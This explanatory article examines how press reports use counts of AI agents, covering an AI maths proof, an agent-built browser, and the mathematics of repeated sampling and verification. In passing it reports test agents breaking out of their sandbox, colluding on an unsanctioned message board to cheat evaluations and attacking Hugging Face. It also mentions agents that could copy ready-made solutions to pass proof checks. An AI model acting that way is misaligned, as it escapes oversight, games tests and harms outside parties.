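# How press reports count AI agents, and what the counts say about capability

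## What is being counted when a report counts AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal. Companies often run many agents at once, and reports of the results tend to lead with the number. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked in the group that produced a proof about the motion of fluids. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison described thousands of agents that built a web browser. The press and the industry call such a group a swarm, whether or not the agents cooperate. An agent count, the number of agents that a report gives, can cover attempts at a task, workers, test runs, or entries in a company's staffing plan.

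### How an agent works

Programmers long distrusted the word "agent" because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users before settling on one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM (large language model) is a program that continues a given text.

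The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into whole numbers. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which is six tokens with a space at the end. Providers charge by the token, so the number of tokens a model reads and writes is a convenient measure of the computing a job took. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Willison's *Subagents* reports that in March 2026 the limits generally topped out at around 1,000,000 tokens, and that benchmarks often showed better results below 200,000.

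A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions, and turns some of its text into action. Suppose a user asks for the weather in San Francisco. The harness has already given the model a description of a weather tool and how to request it. The model writes a request, and the harness finds it in the text and calls the weather service. The harness then adds the answer to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or some other condition stops it. A run is one agent's attempt at a task from start to finish. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this a "trial" and points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

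The model keeps nothing between requests. Each request starts from what Willison calls a blank slate, and the harness provides continuity by replaying the conversation so far. One model can therefore serve many agents at once. To add an agent, an operator opens a new conversation with its own context window and pays for its tokens, without having to train a new model. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser project at the software company Cursor, told Willison that one large machine could run about 300 agents at once because agents spend much of their time thinking rather than running tools.

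An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task. When Willison asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change how his blog displays edits, it first started a fresh copy of itself to find the relevant files. A report could count that as one agent or two. Willison thinks subagents are useful mainly because they save space in the parent agent's context window, so the count can rise only because that space is limited. It can also rise by mistake. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query.

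### What "100 agents" can cover

Suppose a firm can start 100 copies of one model and has two jobs for them. One is to rewrite the dates in 100 files in a new format, which takes ten minutes a file. The other is to solve a mathematical puzzle that would take an expert a week. The firm can use its copies in several ways, and each time it can truthfully announce that it used 100 agents.

The firm might give all 100 copies the puzzle and keep them apart. Three return a correct solution, with no help from the 97 that fail. Engineers call this repeated sampling, which means running the same task many times independently and keeping any success. The firm now has some evidence that an agent working alone can solve a week-long puzzle about three times in a hundred. That is impressive for such a hard puzzle, but it is unreliable, and it is useful in practice only if the firm can tell the three good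 solutions from the 97 bad ones.

If each copy gets one of the files instead, the 100 agents finish the folder in ten minutes, while one agent working at the same pace would need almost 17 hours. None of them does anything harder than reformat the dates in a file. Willison has worked this way on a small scale, running the same instructions on six separate software projects in six terminal windows. The gain in speed can also be much smaller than the number of agents. The makers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, advertised swarms of up to 100 subagents that cut the time for a task by a factor of up to 4.5.

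Dividing the work sometimes does more than save time. Anthropic asked its research system to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent split the job among subagents, and the system found the answers. Each look-up was easy, but Anthropic reports that a single agent, searching slowly for one thing after another, failed to find them.

The firm could also put its 100 copies on the puzzle as a team. One copy proves an intermediate result and posts it, another finds a hole in the proof, and a third repairs the hole and carries on. If they reach a solution, the group has solved a week-long puzzle, but nobody knows what any one copy could have done alone. OpenAI's 10,000 was a count of this kind. It included agents that ran at the same time in one group and could message each other, and excluded other groups that worked on other versions of the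 question. But partway through, OpenAI gathered the most useful insights from each group and used them to guide the others, so the 10,000 agents that found the proof drew on the work of agents outside the count. A much smaller team, of nearly 100 agents, had already settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.

Many agents working on one project are not always a team in this sense. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes subagents, which normally just return a result to the agent that called them, from agent teams, whose members message each other directly. In Cursor's browser project, planning agents created tasks and worker agents carried them out. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the workers did not coordinate with each other. Lin had first tried a design in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared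 file. A report that 20 agents were at work would have been correct, but they slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file.

A firm that only wants to know how good its model is may pick 20 puzzles, have the model try each one five times, and run all 100 attempts side by side. In Harbor, a software framework for such tests, the whole set is called a job, and its trials run in parallel. Testers repeat each task because, as Anthropic notes, a model's outputs vary from one run to the next. Here 100 is a sample size. If 40 of the runs succeed, the estimated success rate is 40 per cent, and a test with 1,000 runs would make that estimate more precise without making the model any better.

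Counts also depend on the period they cover. If the firm ran ten copies at a time on its folder and replaced each copy when it finished a file, it would start 100 agents in under two hours but never have more than ten running. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives both kinds of figure for a project at Anthropic in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Sixteen agents worked in parallel, and over two weeks they went through nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which began with no memory of the last. A headline writer could pick either number, and the larger is about 125 times the smaller.

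The figures for the browser vary in the same way. Lin's article mentions hundreds of concurrent agents, but Lin told Willison the peak was about 2,000, across several machines. During that conversation, Lin showed the screen of one of those machines, which listed nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 tasks done. If each task had one worker, that machine was running 120 agents at that moment and had started more than 350.

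Some counts are not tied to any task. Market Realist reported that Bob Sternfels, the chief executive of the consultancy McKinsey, described a workforce of 60,000 made up of 40,000 people and 20,000 AI agents, and later corrected the second figure to about 25,000. Adding the two figures together treats an agent as a kind of employee. Willison finds this usage common among business people without a technical background, and warns that it is hard to get a clear answer from them about what an agent is. The invented firm would have 100 agents in this sense as soon as it set up 100 assistants with different job titles, even if half of them never opened a file. It could also announce 100 more for next year, but neither figure would show whether the model can solve the puzzle.

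### Why 100 copies are not 100 experts

Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. A reader who hears of 100 agents may instead picture 100 specialists, who have learned different things, so a problem that defeats one may be routine for another. If the firm's puzzle requires a theorem that the model never learned, all 100 copies lack it and must either work it out or, if the harness has a search tool, look it up.

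The copies diverge once they start running. A model's output is partly random, so two runs with identical instructions can take different routes, and each copy then has its own history in its context window. Operators can also give the copies different tasks. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and other groups to prove that it can break down. Carlini made one agent responsible for removing duplicate code and another for documentation. Some systems mix models. In Anthropic's research system, for example, a Claude Opus 4 agent directed Claude Sonnet 4 subagents.

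Without such steering, copies easily end up doing the same work. Anthropic reports that when the lead agent in its research system gave subagents short, vague instructions, some of them ran exactly the same searches. On a question about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

In Carlini's compiler project, each of the 16 agents could work on a different test as long as the compiler was failing hundreds of them. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is one enormous job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help. Carlini got them moving again with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the agents'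 compiler. Different agents then hit different bugs.

The episode is good evidence that a large number of agents can produce only a small amount of useful work. It is weaker evidence that copies of one model behave alike, since 16 human programmers might also have collided if the build broke at a single point. But Carlini adds that an agent usually picks up the "next most obvious" problem, and copies of one model are likely to pick the same one.

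Extra copies add more computing on the problem. Anthropic analysed performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation. The company concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. This is one company's analysis of a search task, and it may not apply to a mathematical puzzle. But it suggests that an agent count is often a rough proxy for the number of tokens used, which the operator could have reported directly.

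### When a count inflates capability

The firm's announcement is true in every one of these cases, so checking the number will not show whether it misleads. It misleads if readers draw the wrong conclusion about how difficult the work was. A job that needs 100 engineers is usually hard, and someone who reads that 100 agents overhauled a firm's records may assume that job was hard too. For the folder of dates, that assumption is wrong. When 100 agents solved the puzzle, the model did do something difficult, and a reader who dismisses the solution because 100 copies tried underestimates that difficulty.

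An agent count inflates capability when it leads readers to infer that AI systems did harder tasks than the evidence shows. Difficulty here is a property of the task, such as the time a skilled person would need to do it. A count may well be informative about reliability, speed and cost, but these are separate from difficulty. Reports seldom come with a survey of what their readers concluded, so one has to judge what a sentence is likely to lead an ordinary reader to believe and compare that with what the agents did. Evidence can then support or refute the claim that a count inflates capability.

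## How do press reports use the number of agents?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids and one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Nightly, an Australian site, reprinted a New York Times story by Cade Metz as *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem*, a headline that goes on to give the time, 88 hours, and the number of agents, 10,000. Quanta Magazine and Semafor left the number out of their headlines, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* and *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026), though Quanta gave it in the first sentence of its article.

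OpenAI had written that the group that found the proof had "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents", a rough figure that the true number could be some way above or below. Metz and the technology site TechSpot both wrote "as many as 10,000", which turns the rough figure into a ceiling. In Science News, the summary line of Conover's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) has "thousands of agents". The Nightly's headline omitted the word "concurrent", so readers could not tell whether the figure was a peak or a running total. It also omitted that the figure covered only one group, and so understated the size of the whole effort.

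Reporters made larger errors when they combined the number of agents with other figures. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that around 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for 88 hours. According to OpenAI, the 88 hours began when the first agents launched, and the company moved agents over from other problems partway through. Multiplying the two figures gives 880,000 hours of agent work, which is more than OpenAI described. After describing the Navier–Stokes run, Quanta reported that the agents sent almost 5 million messages "in total". That figure covered every problem OpenAI tried, and the Navier–Stokes work accounted for 2.7 million of the messages.

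Two of the reports also don't clearly distinguish agents from models. TechSpot contrasted OpenAI's "multi-agent setup" with "a single model attempting the problem alone", and Metz called the agents "AI systems". All the agents ran on one internal model, which OpenAI replaced with a further trained version during the effort. This may only be loose wording, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had combined thousands of different, specialized AIs.

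### From one agent to 1,200

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early reports of the attack described a single agent, but later reports described hundreds.

On 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company used the word "swarm" once for the attacker's short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and once for its automated actions, but never for agents. After OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, the singular became the usual wording. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* uses it in the headline and opens with "the OpenAI agent" on a hacking spree. A week later, the wording was mixed. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second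 account during model testing* (2026) uses the plural in its headline, but its text says "an OpenAI agent" broke into Hugging Face.

On 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a review of the agents' messages and transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of those had joined the attack. Press reports differed in which number they put in the headline. The trade publication SC Media UK used the larger one in *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, a headline that continues "in lead-up to Hugging Face attack". The wording is accurate, but a reader who skims it is likely to think that all 1,200 agents joined the attack. Washington Examiner used the smaller number in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Forlini's (2026) article in Fortune, *OpenAI, independent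 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives both numbers only in the text, where it describes the smaller as "a whopping 700".

The Washington Examiner wrote that the incident was "much larger than previously believed", with 700 agents "instead of one or two". Far more agents took part than the July reports implied, but the damage to Hugging Face had not grown. No one had counted one agent in July, and "an AI agent" was a convenient name for an attacker whose make-up outsiders did not know. Only the 700 is a count, so the difference between the two figures cannot show that the attack was harder to carry out than people had thought.

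Both August figures are also running totals, so neither measures how many agents were attacking at any one moment. SC Media UK explains that agents came and went as they discovered the message board, finished their runs or used up their token budgets, and Forlini notes that the 700 joined the attack over time.

### Hundreds or thousands

When Cursor's browser became known in January 2026, reports gave two different counts of the agents used to build it. Lin wrote of "hundreds of concurrent agents" in the first article about the browser, and reporters who worked from that article repeated the figure. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* has "hundreds" in its opening paragraph, and Goldman's (2026) Fortune story, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, has it a little further down. On the day Goldman's story appeared, Simon Willison published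 an interview with Lin that had "thousands" in the headline.

Lin does not explain the change from "hundreds" to "thousands", but "hundreds" may refer to the agents on one of Cursor's machines and "thousands" to the peak of about 2,000 across all of them. A later article by Lin, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes software built to manage "many thousands of agents". The reported number of agents grew roughly tenfold, but the browser was the same one throughout and did not load pages any better.

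Another change in wording matters more for capability. Lin's first article said many agents were needed because single agents "are slow for complex projects". In Goldman's story, single agents "are limited to focused, small tasks". This changes a claim about speed into one about what a single agent can do at all, and it makes the group look like the source of an ability that its members lack. But in the interview with Willison, Lin recalls single agents making "good progress" on the browser before Cursor tried a group.

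The claims about the browser itself also became stronger in the press. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that it "kind of works". The Decoder's headline called it "a working browser", although the article mentions visible glitches. Readers of that headline might well overestimate what the agents achieved, for reasons unrelated to the number of agents.

### Ten reports side by side

The table compares ten reports on the three events, including Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The reports are examples rather than a sample of AI journalism, so they cannot show how often reporters lead with a count or leave out the context.

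| Report | Number given | What the original source counted | Is the task's difficulty stated? | Is the cost stated? | Is there a single-agent comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot on the proof | "As many as 10,000", in text | Agents running at once in the group that found the proof | Yes | Likely millions of dollars | No |
| Metz on the proof | 10,000 in The Nightly's headline, "as many as" in text | As above | Yes | Likely millions | No |
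| Quanta Magazine on the proof | 10,000, in text only | As above | Yes, at length | Several million | No |
| Axios on the proof | Roughly 10,000, in text only | As above | Only by naming the prize | Millions | No |
| Smithsonian Magazine on the proof | Around 10,000, in text only | As above | Yes | Likely millions | No |
| Forlini on the attack | 1,200 and 700, in text only | Agents that used the message board, and agents that joined the attack, at any time in the period | For the test the agents were taking, not for the attack | No | No |
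| Washington Examiner on the attack | 700 in headline, 1,200 added in text | As above | No | No | No |
| Goldman on the browser | "Swarm" in headline, hundreds in text | Agents running at once on one project | Yes | "Expensive", with no figure | An assertion that single agents do only small tasks |
| The Decoder on the browser | "Agent swarm" in headline, hundreds in text | As above | Yes | No | No |
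| Willison on the browser | Thousands in headline, about 2,000 in text | Peak number running at once, across all machines | Yes | No | Lin's recollection of progress with single agents |

The five reports on the proof do rather well at showing how hard the problem was. Each says that it was a Millennium Prize problem and that the work cost millions, so readers don't have to guess the difficulty from the number of agents. If the reports exaggerate, they are more likely to do so in describing the problem. Smithsonian wrote that it had stumped mathematicians for almost 200 years, which is closer to the age of the equations. OpenAI put the age of the open question at roughly 90 years.

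The last column is nearly empty. None of the ten reports describes a test in which one agent tried the same task. Reporters covering the proof could not have run or cited such a test, because OpenAI had neither released the model nor published one. Quanta did mention that nearly 100 agents had settled the related question about fluids without viscosity. That shows readers that a much smaller group could do difficult mathematics, though on a different problem.

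### From announcement to headline

OpenAI's written announcement gives the number of agents, hours, messages and tokens, but not the cost in dollars. According to Axios, executives told reporters on a call that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", with roughly 10,000 agents at work. All five reports on the proof included both figures. None included the number of tokens, about 130 billion of output for the Navier–Stokes work. That number measures the computing used more directly than the number of agents does, but few newspaper readers would know whether 130 billion is a lot.

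Reporters also take numbers from each other. TechSpot credits the New York Times for a quotation from the mathematician Terence Tao. It also includes a remark by the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts that appears in Metz's story, so it probably took "as many as 10,000" from there too. Smithsonian cites the Times, the Wall Street Journal and Axios. The 10,000 figure is one company's estimate, even if a reader finds it in five places. The count for the attack on Hugging Face has better support. METR and Redwood Research derived it from records that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's own report had no such number, but the company called theirs accurate.

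Research on health news gives some idea of how much an announcement can shape coverage. A 2014 study in the medical journal BMJ by the psychologist Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. When a release claimed cause and effect but the paper had found only a correlation, 81 per cent of the news stories also overstated the finding, compared with 18 per cent when the release did not. When a release drew conclusions about humans from research on animals, 86 per cent of the stories did too, compared with 10 per cent otherwise. For advice that went beyond the paper's own, the figures were 58 and 17 per cent. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage.

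The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. The scientists might have made the same overstatements to reporters by phone. It also covers universities and health, not AI companies, which have products to sell. But reporters probably depend on the announcement at least as much when a model is unreleased, because they can't run the model themselves or compare the announcement with a published paper by outsiders.

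Sumner's method flags stories that claim more than their sources, so it would not flag most headlines about agents. The Nightly's claim of 10,000 agents, for example, goes no further than OpenAI's. If an agent count misleads, it does so because the announcement and the story both leave something out, and comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

In 2022 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read more than 50 articles about AI in major publications and described 18 recurring pitfalls, including reusing companies' promotional language, treating company spokespeople as neutral, playing down human labour, and giving performance figures without caveats. They wrote before swarms of agents were in the news, and none of the 18 concerns agent counts, but several still apply. Goldman's headline says the browser agents worked for a week "with no human help". That is true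 of the week, but Lin reports that getting the agents to coordinate well took "extensive experimentation" with their instructions. Goldman quotes an OpenAI engineer on how much the browser reveals about OpenAI's own model, and balances this with Willison, who works for neither company.

### Swarms, orchestras and armies

Cursor itself used the word "swarm". The program that ran its agents was called grind-swarm, as shown on the screen Lin shared with Willison. The word suggests insects, which are individually simple and have no one in charge, but Cursor's agents had planners above them and a judge that decided when to stop. The arrangement closest to a swarm, in which all agents had equal status, failed. The Decoder reports both the hierarchy and the failure under a headline that includes "agent swarm".

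Goldman's text switches to an "orchestra", which correctly implies direction from above but also suggests players with different instruments. Cursor chose different models for some roles, but most of its hundreds of worker agents had the same job. "Army", another popular word for a large group of agents, implies that they obey a commander. That would be badly wrong for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI described the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". The Washington Examiner's "swarm" suits that case better, although one agent often assigned work to others.

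Roberts also used an insect to describe the work on the proof, but his bumblebee stood for the OpenAI researchers, who carried ideas from one group of agents to another. Readers can learn from this comparison, but not from the number of agents, that people helped steer the search. Smithsonian used a plainer term and called the agents "bots". The word is less dramatic, but it may mislead readers by bringing to mind simple programs that post spam rather than agents that can prove theorems.

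### Agents as a workforce

Some reports count agents without saying what the agents achieved. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects its staff to grow from 42,000 to 75,000 people, each with 100 AI agents. The programmer Maxim Khailo calculates in *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* (2026) that this would give Nvidia 7.5 million "workers". That is nearly 180 times its present headcount.

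The sum is correct, but it combines unlike things. An employee is one person with a working week, while an agent may run for ten minutes or ten days, or sit unused, and the forecast doesn't specify which. McKinsey's count of 25,000 agents has the same problem. With the proof, readers could at least consider the theorem as well as the number of agents. Here they have only the number, and the comparison with staff invites them to assume that each agent can do an employee's job. Of the counts in this section, these seem most likely to exaggerate capability.

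Khailo writes that many managers believe ten engineers with 20 agents each can do the work of 200. He uses about four agents at a time and credits them with a large increase in his output, to more than 70,000 lines of code a month. He expects that with eight agents the figure would fall to about 67,000. This is one programmer's estimate, and lines of code are a crude measure, but the estimate shows how a firm could double its number of agents and get slightly less done.

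### Why reporters use the number

Reporters have good reasons to print these numbers. The figure of 10,000 agents was roughly accurate and came from the people who ran them. It is also easy to picture, which matters in a short headline. If a journalist left it out, readers could fairly complain that they had a right to know how many agents the result took.

Leaving out the number of agents can also mislead. The Nightly's headline also gives the time, 88 hours, which on its own would suggest that the model easily produced a famous proof in under four days. The figure of 10,000 agents lets readers see that this speed took an enormous amount of computing. Axios uses the count to make a point about competition, which has little to do with how capable the model is. If the company that sells research tools to mathematicians can also set thousands of agents on their problems, it can compete with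 its own customers on very unequal terms.

The number of agents was a large part of the news about the attack on Hugging Face. Reports in July described one agent on a hacking spree, but in August readers learned that hundreds had worked together through a channel their makers had not approved. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the breach. A count of 700 is more useful than a count of one for deciding how closely a company should watch its agents, even if no single agent was more capable than the July reports had suggested.

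## What do many agents achieve if they do not work together?

A firm with 100 agents can get a lot out of them without any teamwork, either by repeated sampling or by giving each agent its own piece of a large job. The ordinary parallel baseline is what a model achieves in this way with a given amount of computing. Teamwork helps only if a team beats this baseline with the same amount of computing. Suppose one agent solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks, a team of 16 solves 60 per cent, and 16 agents working separately solve 70 per cent. The extra computing then explains the team's whole gain over the single agent, and the teamwork made the result worse.

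### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts have no influence on each other, the probability that two of them both fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds. Researchers call the probability of that pass@k:

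pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 per cent, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The average is one success per 100 attempts, but some sets of 100 contain two or three and others none. If p is one in a million, even 10,000 attempts have only about a 1 per cent chance. If p is zero, pass@k is zero for any k. Three of the firm's 100 copies solved its puzzle, so p there is roughly 3 per cent. At that rate, ten copies would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one solution, and 100 copies would have a 95 per cent chance.

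If each attempt has a probability p of success, a firm needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success. It needs 69 attempts when p is 1 per cent and almost 700,000 when p is one in a million. It is therefore usually wrong to dismiss a hard result as brute force, meaning blind trial of one possibility after another. Random typing on a 27-key typewriter has a chance of about one in 4 × 10^28 of producing a given phrase of 20 characters. Ten thousand attempts would make no practical difference, and a mathematical proof is much longer. If 10,000 separate attempts by a model do produce a proof, its training must already have raised p from practically zero to something like one in a few thousand.

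### Why the gains flatten

In the best-known experiment on repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, up to 250 times. The model solved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues for less money than single attempts with GPT-4o (29.6 per cent for $10.80 in total, compared with 24 per cent for $39).

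Much smaller models gained too. Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each, and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. But the Pythia models, which may have seen less code in training, solved none even with 10,000 attempts, so their chance of success on a single attempt, p, was either zero or too small for that many attempts to help.

These models are long obsolete, but the DeepSeek result shows a problem with the formula that also applies to newer ones. With p at 15.9 per cent, the formula predicts that 250 attempts would solve practically every issue, but the model solved 56 per cent. The prediction is too high because 15.9 per cent is an average over issues of very different difficulty. If p is 50 per cent for one task and zero for another, the average is 25 per cent, for which the formula predicts a 94 per cent success rate in ten tries. But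 the model will almost certainly solve the first task and never solve the second, so the true rate is 50 per cent.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 128 maths problems with an average success rate of 27 per cent per try. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96 per cent of them. The measured rates for each problem give 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

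Mixed difficulty also explains why the average keeps rising slowly for so long. Suppose four tasks have a p of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. With ten attempts at each, a model solves 0.8 of the four on average, with 100 it solves 1.7, and with 1,000 it solves 2.7. Each additional task takes roughly ten times as many attempts as the last. On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails still falls exponentially, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed on individual maths problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They proved that the average failure rate nevertheless falls only as a power law, k^−b, when enough tasks have a p close to zero. If b is 0.3, halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts.

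Researchers often describe this by saying that attempts by one model are correlated, but that need not mean the copies influence each other. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with records of a small Llama model that tried 500 maths problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. The success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. Across the whole set, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was about 0.4, nearly all of it due to differences in difficulty. Each attempt at a problem was like a fresh toss of the same coin, and on some problems that coin almost never came up heads. For anyone who doesn't know p in advance, the most sensible guess after 99 failures is that p is small and that the hundredth copy will fail as well.

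Agents that write software often fail in similar ways too. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the Chinese model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 300 coding issues. One attempt solved 58.4 issues on average, and the next four added 13.1, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.4. On the issues that no attempt solved, two attempts had, on average, both edited 84 per cent of the files that either had edited. The extra attempts therefore did little to explore other parts of the program, though the fault may have been in those files, and the attempts may have made different mistakes inside them.

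The newest models show the same flattening. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 software tasks involving games on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. The table compares such results with what the formula would give if every task had the average p.

| Model and test | Source | Solved with one attempt | Attempts per task | Formula, using the average | Measured |
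|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software issues | Brown and colleagues | 15.9% | 250 | Almost 100% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, maths | Iyengar | 27% | 10 | 96% | 61% |
| GLM-5.1, software issues | Li and colleagues | 19.5% | 5 | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra, game tasks | *CUA-SWE* | 37.9% | 3 | 76% | 62.1% |

How much a model gains from extra attempts also depends on how consistent it is. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved repairing security flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks and some of the time on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded every time on 132 and some of the time on 66, so it gained more from retries and solved more tasks at least once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded some of the time on 92 tasks. Its success rate on a single attempt was 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6 Astra's, but with four attempts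 it solved slightly more tasks. A large gain from extra agents can therefore mean that each one is unreliable.

Combining different models helps more than this suggests, but less than it would if they failed independently. In the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks in four attempts, and three leading models together solved 226 in 12 attempts. More attempts by Opus alone would have produced some of that gain. Iyengar compared mixtures of models at an equal budget. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B added 1.6 percentage points on maths problems. It would have added about 5 if their failures had been unrelated, but both models got stuck on many of the same problems.

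Iyengar also looked at 175 systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, and found 26 issues that none of them had solved. A few of these may be impossible to pass for reasons unrelated to the systems. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

### Picking out the correct answer

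Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but a firm that wants to use the correct answer has to find it first. Brown and colleagues tried to select correct answers to maths problems by taking the most common answer and by using a reward model, a model trained to score answers. With 100 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 per cent of the problems, and with 10,000 samples for 98.4 per cent. Over the same range, the success rate of the best selection method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

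Voting stops improving results because extra attempts only make it clearer which answer is most common. In the records that Bay and Yearick studied, the correct answer appeared among 256 attempts on 88 per cent of problems, but it was the most common answer on only 45 per cent. The outcome of the vote changed little after 64 attempts. If the answer a model gives most often is wrong, running more copies makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

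So repeated sampling needs a verifier, which is a test, proof checker or judge that can tell a correct result from a wrong one. Imperfect verifiers set a limit of their own. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f, and the firm picks at random among the accepted ones. Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a correct answer can never exceed

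tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

however many attempts the firm buys. Take the puzzle with p at 3 per cent, and a verifier that accepts every correct solution and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts it accepts about three correct solutions and one wrong one, which gives a limit of 76 per cent. If p is one in 10,000, the same verifier accepts about 100 wrong solutions for every correct one, and the limit drops to 1 per cent. The harder the task, the more reliable the verifier has to be before thousands of attempts are worth buying.

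Asking the verifier again often doesn't help. Iyengar studied eight language models acting as judges of answers to maths problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. The effective number of independent opinions among n correlated ones is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings on one test. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a similar result for rough numerical estimates. The errors in two estimates by one model correlated at 0.906, so 30 such estimates are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the opinions of 30 copies is therefore hardly better than using a single copy, though 30 copies may have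 a large advantage when searching for a solution that a good verifier can recognise.

Verifiers can also become less reliable as models improve. Iyengar examined wrong programs written by 17 models for a standard set of coding exercises. The exercises' own tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one, presumably because GPT-4o's mistakes were subtler.

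Mathematical proofs are the best case for separate agents, because a proof checker such as Lean checks every step. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write programs and Lean proofs that the programs were correct. Sixteen separate agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 32 turns each, solved 74.1 per cent of the tasks in one set. Splitting the proofs among a team of agents did better with only one of the four models compared. Some of the formal descriptions of what a program should do already contained a working solution, so the researchers had to guard against agents copying it into their programs and proving it correct with no effort. Lean would accept such a proof because it can't check whether the task was worth doing.

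### Dividing a job

The firm's folder of dates divides perfectly among its 100 agents, but most large jobs also have parts that nobody can share out, such as deciding on a design at the start and putting the pieces together at the end. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much those parts matter. If a fraction f of the work divides perfectly among N workers and the rest does not divide at all, then

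speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

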